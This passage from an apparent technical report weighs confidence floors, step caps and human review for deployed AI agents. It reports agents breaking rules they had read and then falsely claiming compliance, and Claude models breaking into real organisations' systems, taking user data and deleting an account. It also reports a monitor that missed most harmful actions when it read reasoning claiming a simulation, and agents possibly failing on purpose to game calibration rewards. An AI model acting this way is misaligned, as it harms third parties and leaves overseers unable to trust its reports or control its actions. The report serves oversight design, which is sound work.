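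Hathidara does not attribute the gain in TextWorld to the calibration reward. In a direct comparison on the same tasks, within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. But across all tasks with mixed outcomes, the average over the first three steps rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, and the agent trained only on format reached 0.52.

An operator who recognizes a hard task before a run starts can send it to a person or a stronger model. Knowing that the task is hard does not help the operator decide which attempts at it to stop, because that requires information about each attempt, such as whether the agent has opened the wrong file or begun to repeat itself.

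### When the score becomes a training target

An agent trained with one of these rewards learns to predict how its answers will be graded. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. A model trained this way should state low confidence in an answer the grader is likely to reject, even if a person would accept it. In the Mumbai example, the MSCR agent's confidence of 0 correctly predicted that the benchmark would mark its answer wrong, but it was a poor summary of the evidence, which included a passage giving the exact date the agent chose. Before relying on a trained score, an operator has to check that the grader used in training judges success by the same standard as the people using the agent.

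Agents can also make their forecasts more accurate by failing on purpose, as the RLCR version of the search agent may have done. But Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy with the same reward, and Hathidara's live agents kept their success rate even though outcome and calibration had equal weight. A developer who tracks only ECE and AUROC during training would miss the problem, because both measures improve when it occurs.

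Training one signal can also damage another. In Hathidara's offline experiments, average token entropy on ALFWorld fell from 0.145 to 0.025 as the model became more certain of its wording. The AUROC of token entropy fell below 0.5 on two other benchmarks, from 0.67 to 0.40 on TextWorld and from 0.81 to 0.43 on WebShop, so lower entropy had become a slight sign of failure. After such training, an operator would have to refit any model fitted to token probabilities, such as the one Zhang, Xiong and Wu used.

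Damani and colleagues also used a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They sampled several answers to the same question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. For example, a model that assigns 0.8 to one date and 0.7 to another must be overconfident in at least one of them. After RLCR training, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets, though not as high as after ordinary training. An operator can run the same check on a new task before labeling any runs, but must sample several answers per question.

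## Unsafe actions taken with high confidence or in few steps

Many operators set confidence floors and step caps to prevent errors and also harms such as unauthorized payments or deleted accounts. An agent sometimes completes its task by causing one of these harms, so a signal that detects errors well can still miss unsafe decisions.

### Four combinations of success and safety

| | No rule broken, no harm | Rule broken or harm done |
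|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Neither signal should flag the run | An accurate success forecast is high, and the run may be short |
| Task not completed | A low forecast or a long run may flag it, though stopping may have been right | A low forecast or a long run may flag it, but because of the failure rather than the harm |

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that completes its task by improper means. Some of its examples come from 32 airline customer-service runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks from the benchmark but an AI judge flagged a breach of procedure. Closer analysis confirmed the breach in 30 of them. In some, the agent offered compensation that the airline's policy did not allow, and in others it misstated the cancellation rules.

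Even a perfect forecast of task success would miss such runs. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks, breaking a rule in 10 of them, and fails to complete the other 30, breaking a rule in 5. The forecast is 1 for every completed run and 0 for the rest. Escalating runs that score below 0.7 catches the 30 incomplete runs, which include 5 of the 15 unsafe ones, but the other 10 unsafe runs pass with the highest possible score. The forecast has an AUROC of 1.0 for success and 0.52 for safety.

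### Rules that agents read and then broke

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios in which an agent can't finish the job without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures and have only one. Nobody is available to approve the rest, so the agent should do the permitted part, stop and report. If a system escalated every run whose forecast chance of finishing the job fell below a threshold, then on these tasks even a perfect forecast would escalate the agents that kept the rule and let through those that broke it to finish.

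The researchers tested 12 open models. They put the rule either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's own instruction. They also ran the agents either normally or with "persistence", which meant telling them to see the task through and automatically sending them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. The table gives the share of runs with a violation.

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
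|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Very few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. With persistence, in 98.3% of the document violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning.

Gemma 4 12B, for instance, had to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature. It tried to sign in someone else's name, and when the tool rejected the signature, it stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. After the second reminder to continue, it noted that an exception procedure was meant only for payments returned by the bank, then used it anyway. In its final report, it claimed to have followed the documentation. When the user stated the same rule directly, the model still followed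 it after six reminders.

Runs with persistence had more violations and a higher median number of tool calls (41, up from 22), but this is weak support for a step cap. Half of the violations that occurred only with persistence happened before the software had sent a single reminder. The software also sends an agent back to work whenever it stops short, so an agent that keeps the rule can run longer than one that breaks it immediately, and a cap could stop many agents that keep the rule. The choice of model mattered far more, with document violations under persistence ranging from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

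The agents' final reports were also a poor safeguard. Lee and colleagues had a judge model examine 178 violations, and it found that the agents falsely claimed compliance in 60 reports and disclosed the breach in only 67. The benchmark did not collect confidence scores, so it can't show which violations a minimum confidence score would have caught. It also covers no proprietary models.

### Asking whether an action is allowed

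An operator could ask the model "is this allowed?" instead of "will this succeed?" and apply the confidence floor to that answer. But Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found that three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters could judge correctly whether an action was allowed and still prefer the forbidden one. They presented each workplace scenario in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action as ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other, it chose among several tool calls. The forbidden action was always technically possible.

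The researchers then used activation steering to test whether the judgment controls the choice. They measured the judgment as

$$m_J = \log p(\text{ALLOW}) - \log p(\text{BLOCK})$$

and the choice as the log-probability of the forbidden action compared with the alternatives. Steering that reliably pushed the judgment toward BLOCK had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the choice as steering of equal strength designed to change the choice itself. The information was still present when the model chose. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations during judgment could identify forbidden actions from its activations during choice, with a best AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88.

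These results measure preference in a simulated workspace, not actions that agents carried out. They suggest that a separate permission check could be useful, but that software outside the model has to enforce the result. An agent asked to consider the rules before it acts may correctly judge that an action is forbidden and still take it.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but did not become more cautious when errors carried severe penalties. Stated confidence may therefore predict whether a model stands by an answer, as Kumaran found, even if the model uses much the same confidence cutoff regardless of the penalty for a mistake.

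### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests. A longer Anthropic assessment in September examined those incidents in depth and added a fourth. The tests required a model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

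| Model | Actions in the run | Early turning point | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | Reaches the real internet at action 30 and chooses a harmful plan by action 69 | Publishes a malicious software package from about action 1,395 |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | Loses its assigned target at action 486 | Starts breaking into a neighboring system at action 772 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | Finds a real company with a similar name at action 1,816 | Starts downloading user data at action 1,841 |

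A cap of 700 actions would have ended all three runs before the harm in the last column, but that number is easy to choose only in hindsight. Opus 4.7 had spent more than 1,800 actions on the target it was supposed to attack, and a 700-action cap would also have stopped any legitimate run of that length. Mythos 5 had settled on its plan within the first 4% of its run. A cap can limit the damage an agent has time to do, but in these runs the number of actions did not show when the agent had left its assigned task.

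Anthropic's account includes no confidence scores from the runs themselves, so an operator has no scores to apply a floor to. Anthropic did ask for probabilities afterward, by replaying part of a transcript and inserting a question. In a replay that stopped soon after Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, Anthropic asked how likely it was that the target was a real outside system, and the model answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, the model lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% and did not stop. If these answers are read as confidence that the action was harmless, they are 0.95 and at least 0.98, which would pass almost any floor.

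Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence better than it did during the run. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Its earlier reasoning seems to have shaped how it interpreted later evidence, so asking the same agent again near the end of a run is not an independent check.

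### What an AI reviewer caught with and without the reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its offline monitor would have caught the incidents. In this monitor, an AI reviewer based on Claude Opus 4.8 reads transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless behavior, followed by a second filter. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when they contained only user messages, tool calls and tool results. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the reviewer accepted this.

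The other two incidents show why hiding the reasoning is not a general solution. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack when the reasoning was visible. It caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. The tool calls and results did not trigger a flag, perhaps because the harm was hard to recognize from them alone.

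*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) compared AI judges with human ones and found that GPT-4.1 and other AI judges often missed unsafe behavior when an agent carried out a harmful request without agreeing to it in words.

An operator can review each transcript twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and investigate if either review raises a flag. The review with reasoning can catch a problem that the agent admits, while the review without it is harder for the agent's explanation to sway. Reviewing twice produces more false alarms, but the published flag rates don't show how many more because they come from transcripts already known to contain an incident. The review with reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

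In July, Anthropic first attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that the targets were part of the simulation, relying on the models' own explanations. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the target look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged this more often but was about as likely to continue. It stopped pursuing the original route only when a tool result explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

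### A deleted user account

The Opus 4.7 incident also included the deletion of live data. A better-known case occurred in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. epheria's *Nerfed Claude* lists that case among the major AI incidents of the past year. The Opus 4.7 case has the advantage of a published timeline.

Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing on the intended target, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read user data, and at actions 1,911 and 1,912 deleted an account and collected chat histories. It had recognized that the company was real but assumed the organizers had included it in the test.

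A cap of 1,900 actions would have prevented the deletion but not the downloads, and a cap of 2,000 would have prevented neither. The agent deleted the account fewer than 100 actions after finding the company. If it had happened to find the company at the start, it could have deleted the account before reaching any cap high enough to let it complete the task.

Anthropic gives no confidence score from the moment of the deletion. In a later replay, Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization and how likely this was, and the model answered yes, with 95%. A required minimum of 80% on that answer would have let it continue. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model conceded that the authorization did not cover this and that it should have stopped. Across repeated samples, the model claimed authorization 75% of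 the time at first, but after the more specific question it conceded every time that the authorization did not cover the live system.

Offering a choice of explanations also revealed more doubt. When asked what the system was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A probability that high is a serious warning for an action such as deleting an account, even if 75% confidence would be acceptable for a web search. A rule requiring a person to approve every deletion would apply regardless of the model's confidence.

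Clear information about permission made Opus 4.7 less likely to act against the real site. In replays from the same incident, it did so about 69% of the time. Adding a business registration record, which made the company look more real, barely changed the rate, at 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases were limited to reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

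### Tests of the signals against unsafe actions

Few studies have directly tested whether confidence or reasoning depth predicts unsafe actions. Bouchard and Chauhan warn that using one of their scores as a safety gate could create false assurance if operators haven't tested it on their own tasks and model.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) comes closest to testing a cap on steps. An adaptive attacker tried to lead agents into unsafe behavior in 180 scenarios, each run once with a limit of four exchanges between attacker and agent and once with a limit of ten. The agents behaved unsafely in 43.3% of runs (78) with the shorter limit and 49.4% (89) with the longer one. The rate rose most in scenarios about errors that build up over many steps, from 62.9% to 80.0%, compared with a rise from 30.9% to 35.5% in the other scenarios. The tighter limit therefore helped, but it reduced the number of unsafe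 runs by only about one in eight. An exchange can include several actions, so the result doesn't translate directly into a step count.

The content of a run's history can matter more than its length, and a step count doesn't capture that content. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 frontier models a log that already contained three unsafe actions and asked them to choose the next action from four options. Adding one sentence that encouraged consistency with the earlier behavior made many models much more likely to choose another unsafe action. With the same sentence but only safe actions in the log, unsafe choices stayed below 7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview switched to unsafe choices after just one unsafe action in its history, and GPT-5.5 switched after three.

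Anthropic saw a similar effect with Mythos 5. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, in 55% when the model had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. Operators might do better to repeat the limits regularly during a run than to state them only in the first message and wait for a cap.

Length can help warn of unsafe actions when a monitor combines it with other information. *NEXUS* (2026) estimates the risk of an agent's plan from nine features, including its length and whether it contains irreversible steps, deletions or sensitive actions. It fits the score on a synthetic benchmark of 428 cases and uses it to decide when to escalate, not as the main detector. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models a run as a series of moves between risk states, with violation as a state the run can't leave. A monitor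 that also took the type of task into account detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. That figure is recall, so it doesn't show how many safe runs the monitor would also stop. Communication and data-handling tasks were more prone to violations than technical ones, so a single step limit wouldn't suit them all.

The evidence on reasoning length comes from chat models answering harmful requests rather than from agents taking actions. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited the reasoning length of three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. On the StrongReject benchmark, harmful answers became steadily less common as the limit fell from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten. On WildJailbreak, they stayed common until the reasoning was extremely short or switched off. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that long, well-structured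 responses were not harmful in themselves. The concentration of risky content in the reasoning was a much better predictor of the answer's risk, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. Neither result supports a particular reasoning limit for an agent that has to plan a complex task.

Another option is to let the agent quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Plaut et al., 2025) argues that agents become safer when they can withdraw from situations in which they lack confidence. Anthropic's incidents give this some support. In replays where the internal research model had a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so,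 and it went on to break into a third party's systems.

### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that even one hand-off can make a large difference. It compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager split the work among eight coders. A cap on delegation depth is based on the assumption that risk grows with the number of hand-offs, but this team's depth was only one, so a cap of two would never have stopped it.

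In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. A system that met the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases. No system could meet both goals, so a forecast of "success" would be ambiguous unless the operator specified which goal counted.

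With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator can't infer how safe a team is from how safe its members are or from the team's results on another task.

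The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent attends to its own part and none takes charge of the whole. They used a model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete system, discovered harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for these behaviors. The labeling model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the recommender task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

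Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and make one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this made the teams as safe as the single agent without reducing the number of hand-offs. Operators learn more from checking whether someone has tested the finished system than from counting how many agents handled it.

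## Setting a confidence floor and a step limit in a deployed agent

An operator who wants to use these signals has to set a specific confidence floor and step limit. Published templates and software defaults provide many values, but rarely with evidence that they suit a particular agent.

### Thresholds in current guidance and software

The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Governance Fundamentals* sorts Microsoft 365 agents at financial firms into three zones: personal use (Zone 1), team use (Zone 2) and enterprise production (Zone 3). The framework's routing specification, *Spec: Confidence / Uncertainty Capture and Routing* (version of January 2026), combines the zone with the type of decision and a confidence band. These are the rules for Zone 3:

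| Confidence | Information or recommendation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | Allow | Allow if the firm has authorized this kind of action |
| Medium | Human review | Block and escalate |
| Low | Escalate | Block and escalate |

The firm computes confidence from rules, so it doesn't have to come from the model. The rules are based on how many sources the agent used, whether they conflict, and whether the agent ran into a policy block. The specification recommends three confidence bands instead of a numeric score, which it allows only if the score is calibrated. Some events, such as a prohibited action or a detected attack on the agent's prompt, lead to escalation or a block regardless of the band.

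In a companion document, FSI-AgentGov's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Trigger Definitions* (2026), scores below 0.7 lead to human review and scores below 0.5 to a block. The floor is 0.6 in Zone 2, 0.7 in Zone 3 (described as "strict"), and 0.85 for agents that carry out pre-approved actions. The document cites no error rates for any of these scores and tells firms to adjust them to their risk appetite. Other triggers apply regardless of confidence, including any wire transfer and any transaction above $25,000.

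The framework also caps delegation depth. *Control 2.17* forbids delegation in Zone 1 and allows two levels in Zone 2 and three in Zone 3, again without data to support these limits. Microsoft's Copilot Studio doesn't enforce such limits, so each firm has to program them itself.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into tiers by impact and reversibility, without using the agent's confidence. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. Software outside the agent enforces the tiers.

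Step limits in agent software are mostly there to stop runaway programs. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of its Agents SDK documentation, describes a limit on turns. In each turn, the model replies, and the software then runs the requested tools, hands the task to another agent, or ends the run. One reply can request several tool calls, so a turn limit doesn't strictly limit the number of actions. The default is 10 turns, according to a copy of the version 0.6.0 documentation on Tessl.

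LangGraph, another widely used toolkit, limits the number of "supersteps", rounds in which one or more parts of the program run. A tutorial by Machine Learning Plus gives the default limit as 25, though newer versions may differ. In a simple agent that alternates between the model and its tools, 25 supersteps allow about 12 rounds of tool use. According to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, the limit is meant to prevent infinite loops. A LangChain troubleshooting guide warns that complex programs may reach the default limit naturally, and its example raises the limit to 1,000. Neither toolkit presents its limit as a sign that longer runs are less reliable.

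### What governments recommend

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends requiring human approval for high-impact actions, classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and adding controls that interrupt long-running tasks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It mentions a confidence score only as useful information to show the reviewer. It also suggests alerts for too many repeated tool calls, but leaves the threshold to the operator.

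Neither document's advice on human approval includes a minimum confidence score or a maximum number of steps. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, plans a series of security controls for agents but does not expect to finish it until 2027.

The joint guidance also advises that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. A floor on stated confidence fits poorly with this advice because, although the operator sets the floor, the confidence the agent states determines whether a person sees the action.

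### Deriving the floor from costs

Suppose an undetected failure costs $L$, a review costs $r$, and a reviewer catches every error before it does harm. If an action has a probability $p$ of being right, acting without review has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Skipping the review is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L < r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

With a review at $25 and a failure at $500, the floor is $1 - 25/500 = 0.95$. The same formula shows what a published floor implies about the cost of a failure:

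| Floor | Failure cost that justifies it, if a review costs $25 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | $63 |
| 0.70 | $83 |
| 0.85 | $167 |
| 0.95 | $500 |
| 0.995 | $5,000 |

A floor of 0.7 is therefore right only if a failure costs about 3.3 times as much as a review. A badly worded answer to a customer may cost that much, but the same Zone 3 settings allow transactions of up to $5,000, and an error in a transaction that size could cost far more than $83.

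The formula requires the true probability, so using a miscalibrated score can be very expensive. If an agent takes 1,000 actions with a stated confidence of 0.95 but only 60% are right, the operator expects 50 failures costing $25,000 and sees no reason to prefer reviews at the same total price. The 400 actual failures cost $200,000, so skipping the reviews costs $175,000 more than doing them.

Underconfidence usually costs less than overconfidence. If actions with a stated confidence of 0.6 are right 97% of the time, the operator spends $25 reviewing each one to avoid an expected loss of $15. This wastes $10 per action, compared with $175 in the overconfident case.

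### Reviewers who miss errors

Real reviewers catch only a share $d$ of the errors. A reviewed action then costs $r + (1-p)(1-d)L$ on average, and the floor becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{dL}$$

If reviewers catch half of all errors, the floor in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If they catch one in five, it falls to 0.75. The floor falls because each review prevents less harm for the same price, and the actions that skip review are no safer than before.

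Running a risky action can be a bad choice with or without review. An action with a 60% chance of being right has an expected cost of $200 without review and $125 with a reviewer who catches half the errors. If leaving the action undone costs less than $125, the operator should block it.

Reviewers also reject some correct actions. In the example where they catch half the errors, if they also wrongly reject 5% of correct actions, at a cost of $100 each, the floor drops further, from 0.90 to 0.88.

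Operators can't judge a reviewer's accuracy by the approval rate alone. Under FSI-AgentGov's targets, reviewers check fewer than 10% of interactions and approve more than 90% of those they check. In a system that meets both targets, reviewers change or stop fewer than 1% of all interactions. If the agent made a serious mistake in 5% of interactions, reviewers would catch fewer than one in five of those mistakes.

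IMDA, by contrast, treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping and very short response times as a possible sign of fatigue. A high approval rate could still be healthy where every wire transfer needs a signature, since most transfers are fine. An operator can measure $d$ directly by mixing cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Reviewers' time is limited too. At ten minutes per case, one person can review 48 cases in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and sends 20% to review needs more than four full-time reviewers. With only two, the operator should choose the cases where review saves the most, $(1-p)dL - r$, rather than those with the lowest confidence. With a perfect reviewer, checking an action with $10,000 at stake and 0.97 confidence saves $275 on average, while checking one with $200 at stake and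 0.70 confidence saves $35. A single confidence floor of 0.9 would send only the second case to a reviewer.

### Choosing a floor from local records

The most direct way to set a floor is to label a sample of finished runs as successes or failures and count the failures at each score level. The sample must include runs that nobody reviewed at the time. If the operator labels only escalated runs, they learn nothing about high-scoring runs, where undetected failures occur. The routing specification sensibly calls for firms to sample high-, medium- and low-confidence work every month or quarter and to track confident outputs that turn out wrong.

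Here is an invented sample of 1,000 runs:

| Score | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 250 | 40 | 16% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 44 | 22% |
| Below 0.80 | 150 | 76 | 51% |

On the risk-coverage curve, a floor of 0.95 lets 40% of runs through with a failure rate of 10%, a floor of 0.90 lets 65% through at 12%, and a floor of 0.80 lets 85% through at 15%. The next table shows the total cost of each floor, again assuming perfect reviewers at $25 per review.

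| Policy | Total if a failure costs $100 | Total if a failure costs $200 | Total if a failure costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $20,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Floor at 0.80 | $16,150 | $28,550 | $65,750 |
| Floor at 0.90 | $16,750 | $24,750 | $48,750 |
| Floor at 0.95 | $19,000 | $23,000 | $35,000 |
| Review everything | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The cheapest policy depends on the cost of a failure. When a failure costs $500, reviewing every run is cheapest, because even the most confident group fails 10% of the time, above the break-even rate of 5%. An operator who trusted the formula's floor of 0.95 without checking it would pay $10,000 more than necessary. When a failure costs $200, a floor of 0.95 is cheapest, but it saves only 8% compared with reviewing every run.

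When costs vary between actions, the operator can use the same records to recalibrate the scores. The operator replaces each raw score with the success rate measured for similar scores, so a raw 0.96 becomes 0.90, and then applies the cost formula to each action separately. With a recalibrated score of 0.90, a $100 action would go ahead because its floor is 0.75, but a $500 action would need a review.

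Having enough labels matters most for the runs that will skip review. With 40 failures in 400 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 7% to 13%. With 4 failures in 40 runs, it is about 4% to 23%, which is too wide to tell whether the true rate is above 5%. If a sample of $n$ runs contains no failures, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 labeled runs with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600.

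These figures assume independent runs. Ten attempts at the same task provide less information than attempts at ten different tasks. The operator should also test the chosen floor on runs that weren't used to choose it, because the floor that looks best out of several probably does so partly by luck.

A model update requires new labels because the calibration of fitted scores transferred poorly between model families. IMDA lists model updates and changes to tools among the triggers for a review of the whole system. Before labels are available, the operator can compare the share of runs that pass the floor before and after the update. If the share jumps from 40% to 70%, the agent may have improved, or it may just state higher confidence. Until the new labels are available, sending reviewers a larger random sample of passing runs limits the damage if the agent has not improved.

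### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past records to provide a guarantee without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. The usual form produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. Developers can use the same idea to set a confidence floor.

Suppose the operator wants no more than a share $\alpha$ of failures to pass. The operator sorts the scores of $n$ known failures from lowest to highest, takes the score in position

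$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

and lets through only runs with a higher score. With 99 failed runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the floor is the 90th score. The next failed run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of landing above the 90th score is at most 10%.

This guarantee holds for any score, even a random number. But a random score would also pass only about 10% of successful runs, so nearly all runs would go to review. The guarantee also does not limit the failure rate among the runs that pass. Suppose 20% of runs fail and a tenth of those pass the floor, which is 2% of all runs. If a fairly good score passes 40% of successful runs, about 6% of the passing runs are failures. With the random score, 20% are failures, the same as with no floor.

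The 10% is also an average over all failures, so the floor may let through 2% of failures on one kind of task and 30% on another.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. Lin and colleagues point out that many uncertainty methods make the stronger assumption that the data are independent and come from the same distribution, which generally fails for agents that interact with an environment over several steps. Steps aren't exchangeable either, because step 30 depends on what the agent did at step 5 and can't trade places with step 2 of another run. A hundred runs of 30 steps therefore don't provide 3,000 exchangeable examples.

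Whole runs can still be exchangeable if the tasks come from the same source and the agent stays the same. To set a floor that applies at every step, the operator can represent each successful run by its lowest score. With 99 successful runs, a floor at the 10th-lowest of these values would interrupt at most 10% of future successful runs on average. The Bartels run would count as a single example, with a value of 55. This method limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many failures the floor catches. A model update or a new kind of customer breaks the exchangeability assumption again.

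### Choosing a step cap

Records can set the cap in much the same way. For each possible cap, the operator counts the runs still going at that step and how many of them eventually succeeded. Suppose $N_t$ runs reach step $t$, $S_t$ of them go on to succeed, and they take $m_t$ more steps on average. If a success is worth $V$ and a step costs $c$, continuing is worthwhile on average when

$$\frac{S_t}{N_t}\,V > c\,m_t$$

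In an invented example, a success is worth $20 and each step costs 10 cents. At step 40, 200 runs are still going and 60 of them will succeed, after an average of 25 more steps. Continuing is worth $6 per run and costs $2.50. At step 80, 80 runs remain, 4 will succeed, and the average remaining length is 30 steps. Continuing is now worth $1 per run and costs $3, so it makes sense to cap runs at step 80 but not at step 40.

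This calculation needs data from runs that went past the proposed cap. Once a cap is in force, letting a small random share of runs continue past it keeps the data current, as long as those runs can't do serious harm.

A step limit well above the length of a typical run can still mostly stop runs that would have succeeded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 on five software tasks with a limit of 60 turns, although the median run on each task took between 12 and 38. Of the 112 runs that the limit stopped, 108 completed successfully when repeated with a limit of 120. The lower limit also affected agents with sparse instructions more, because they took more turns. On ALFWorld, by contrast, few of the runs that were still going late succeeded, so operators can only tell which pattern applies from their own agent's records.

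*Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested a common cap on run length, the 75th percentile of past runs, on five sets of coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B. Stopping runs at the cap saved 13% to 21% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. Such a cap stops about a quarter of runs, so roughly a third to two thirds of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Submitting the patch as it stood at the cap reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points for the same saving.

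How an agent handles reaching its step limit therefore matters almost as much as where the limit is set. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer using OpenAI's toolkit describes losing the results of completed work when a run hit the limit. OpenAI now documents a handler that returns a controlled final message instead of an error, but developers still have to save any intermediate results themselves.

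Telling the agent how much of its step limit it has used can also help. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents limited to 120 commands tended to use them all on exploring and submit nothing, until the researchers began telling them after each command how many they had used.

A single turn cap, like a single cap on reasoning length, rarely suits several models. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) had agents improve robot programs after feedback. DeepSeek V4 took the most turns and wrote about 69,000 tokens of reasoning per round of feedback, yet gained only 6 points. GPT-6 Sol gained 20 points with about 3,200 tokens.

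### Loops and costs

A step cap reliably ends a run in which an agent keeps repeating itself. It also limits spending, and lowering the cap reduces that limit more than proportionally. In coding runs by open-weight models, *TurnCost* (2026) found that cost grew with the number of turns raised to the power 1.23, because the model rereads its growing history at every turn. By that estimate, doubling the number of turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3.

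An operator mainly concerned with money or time can limit those directly. Which limit a run reaches first varies by task and model. In *CodeClash* (2025), some models often used up their 30 turns, while runs almost never reached the $1 cost limit. In *Codoku* (2026), a set of programming puzzles, 784 of 1,500 runs exhausted a budget; 694 of these reached the time limit, and only 56 reached the limit on requests to the model.

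None of these limits catches a quick mistake, such as an email to the wrong customer at step 3 of a five-step run.

### Using both rules together

Whether a cap adds anything to a confidence floor depends on how many of the same failures they catch. In another invented set of 1,000 runs, each rule alone flags 80 of 200 failures and 80 of 800 successes:

| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Low score and long run | 50 | 20 |
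| Low score only | 30 | 60 |
| Long run only | 30 | 60 |
| Neither | 90 | 660 |

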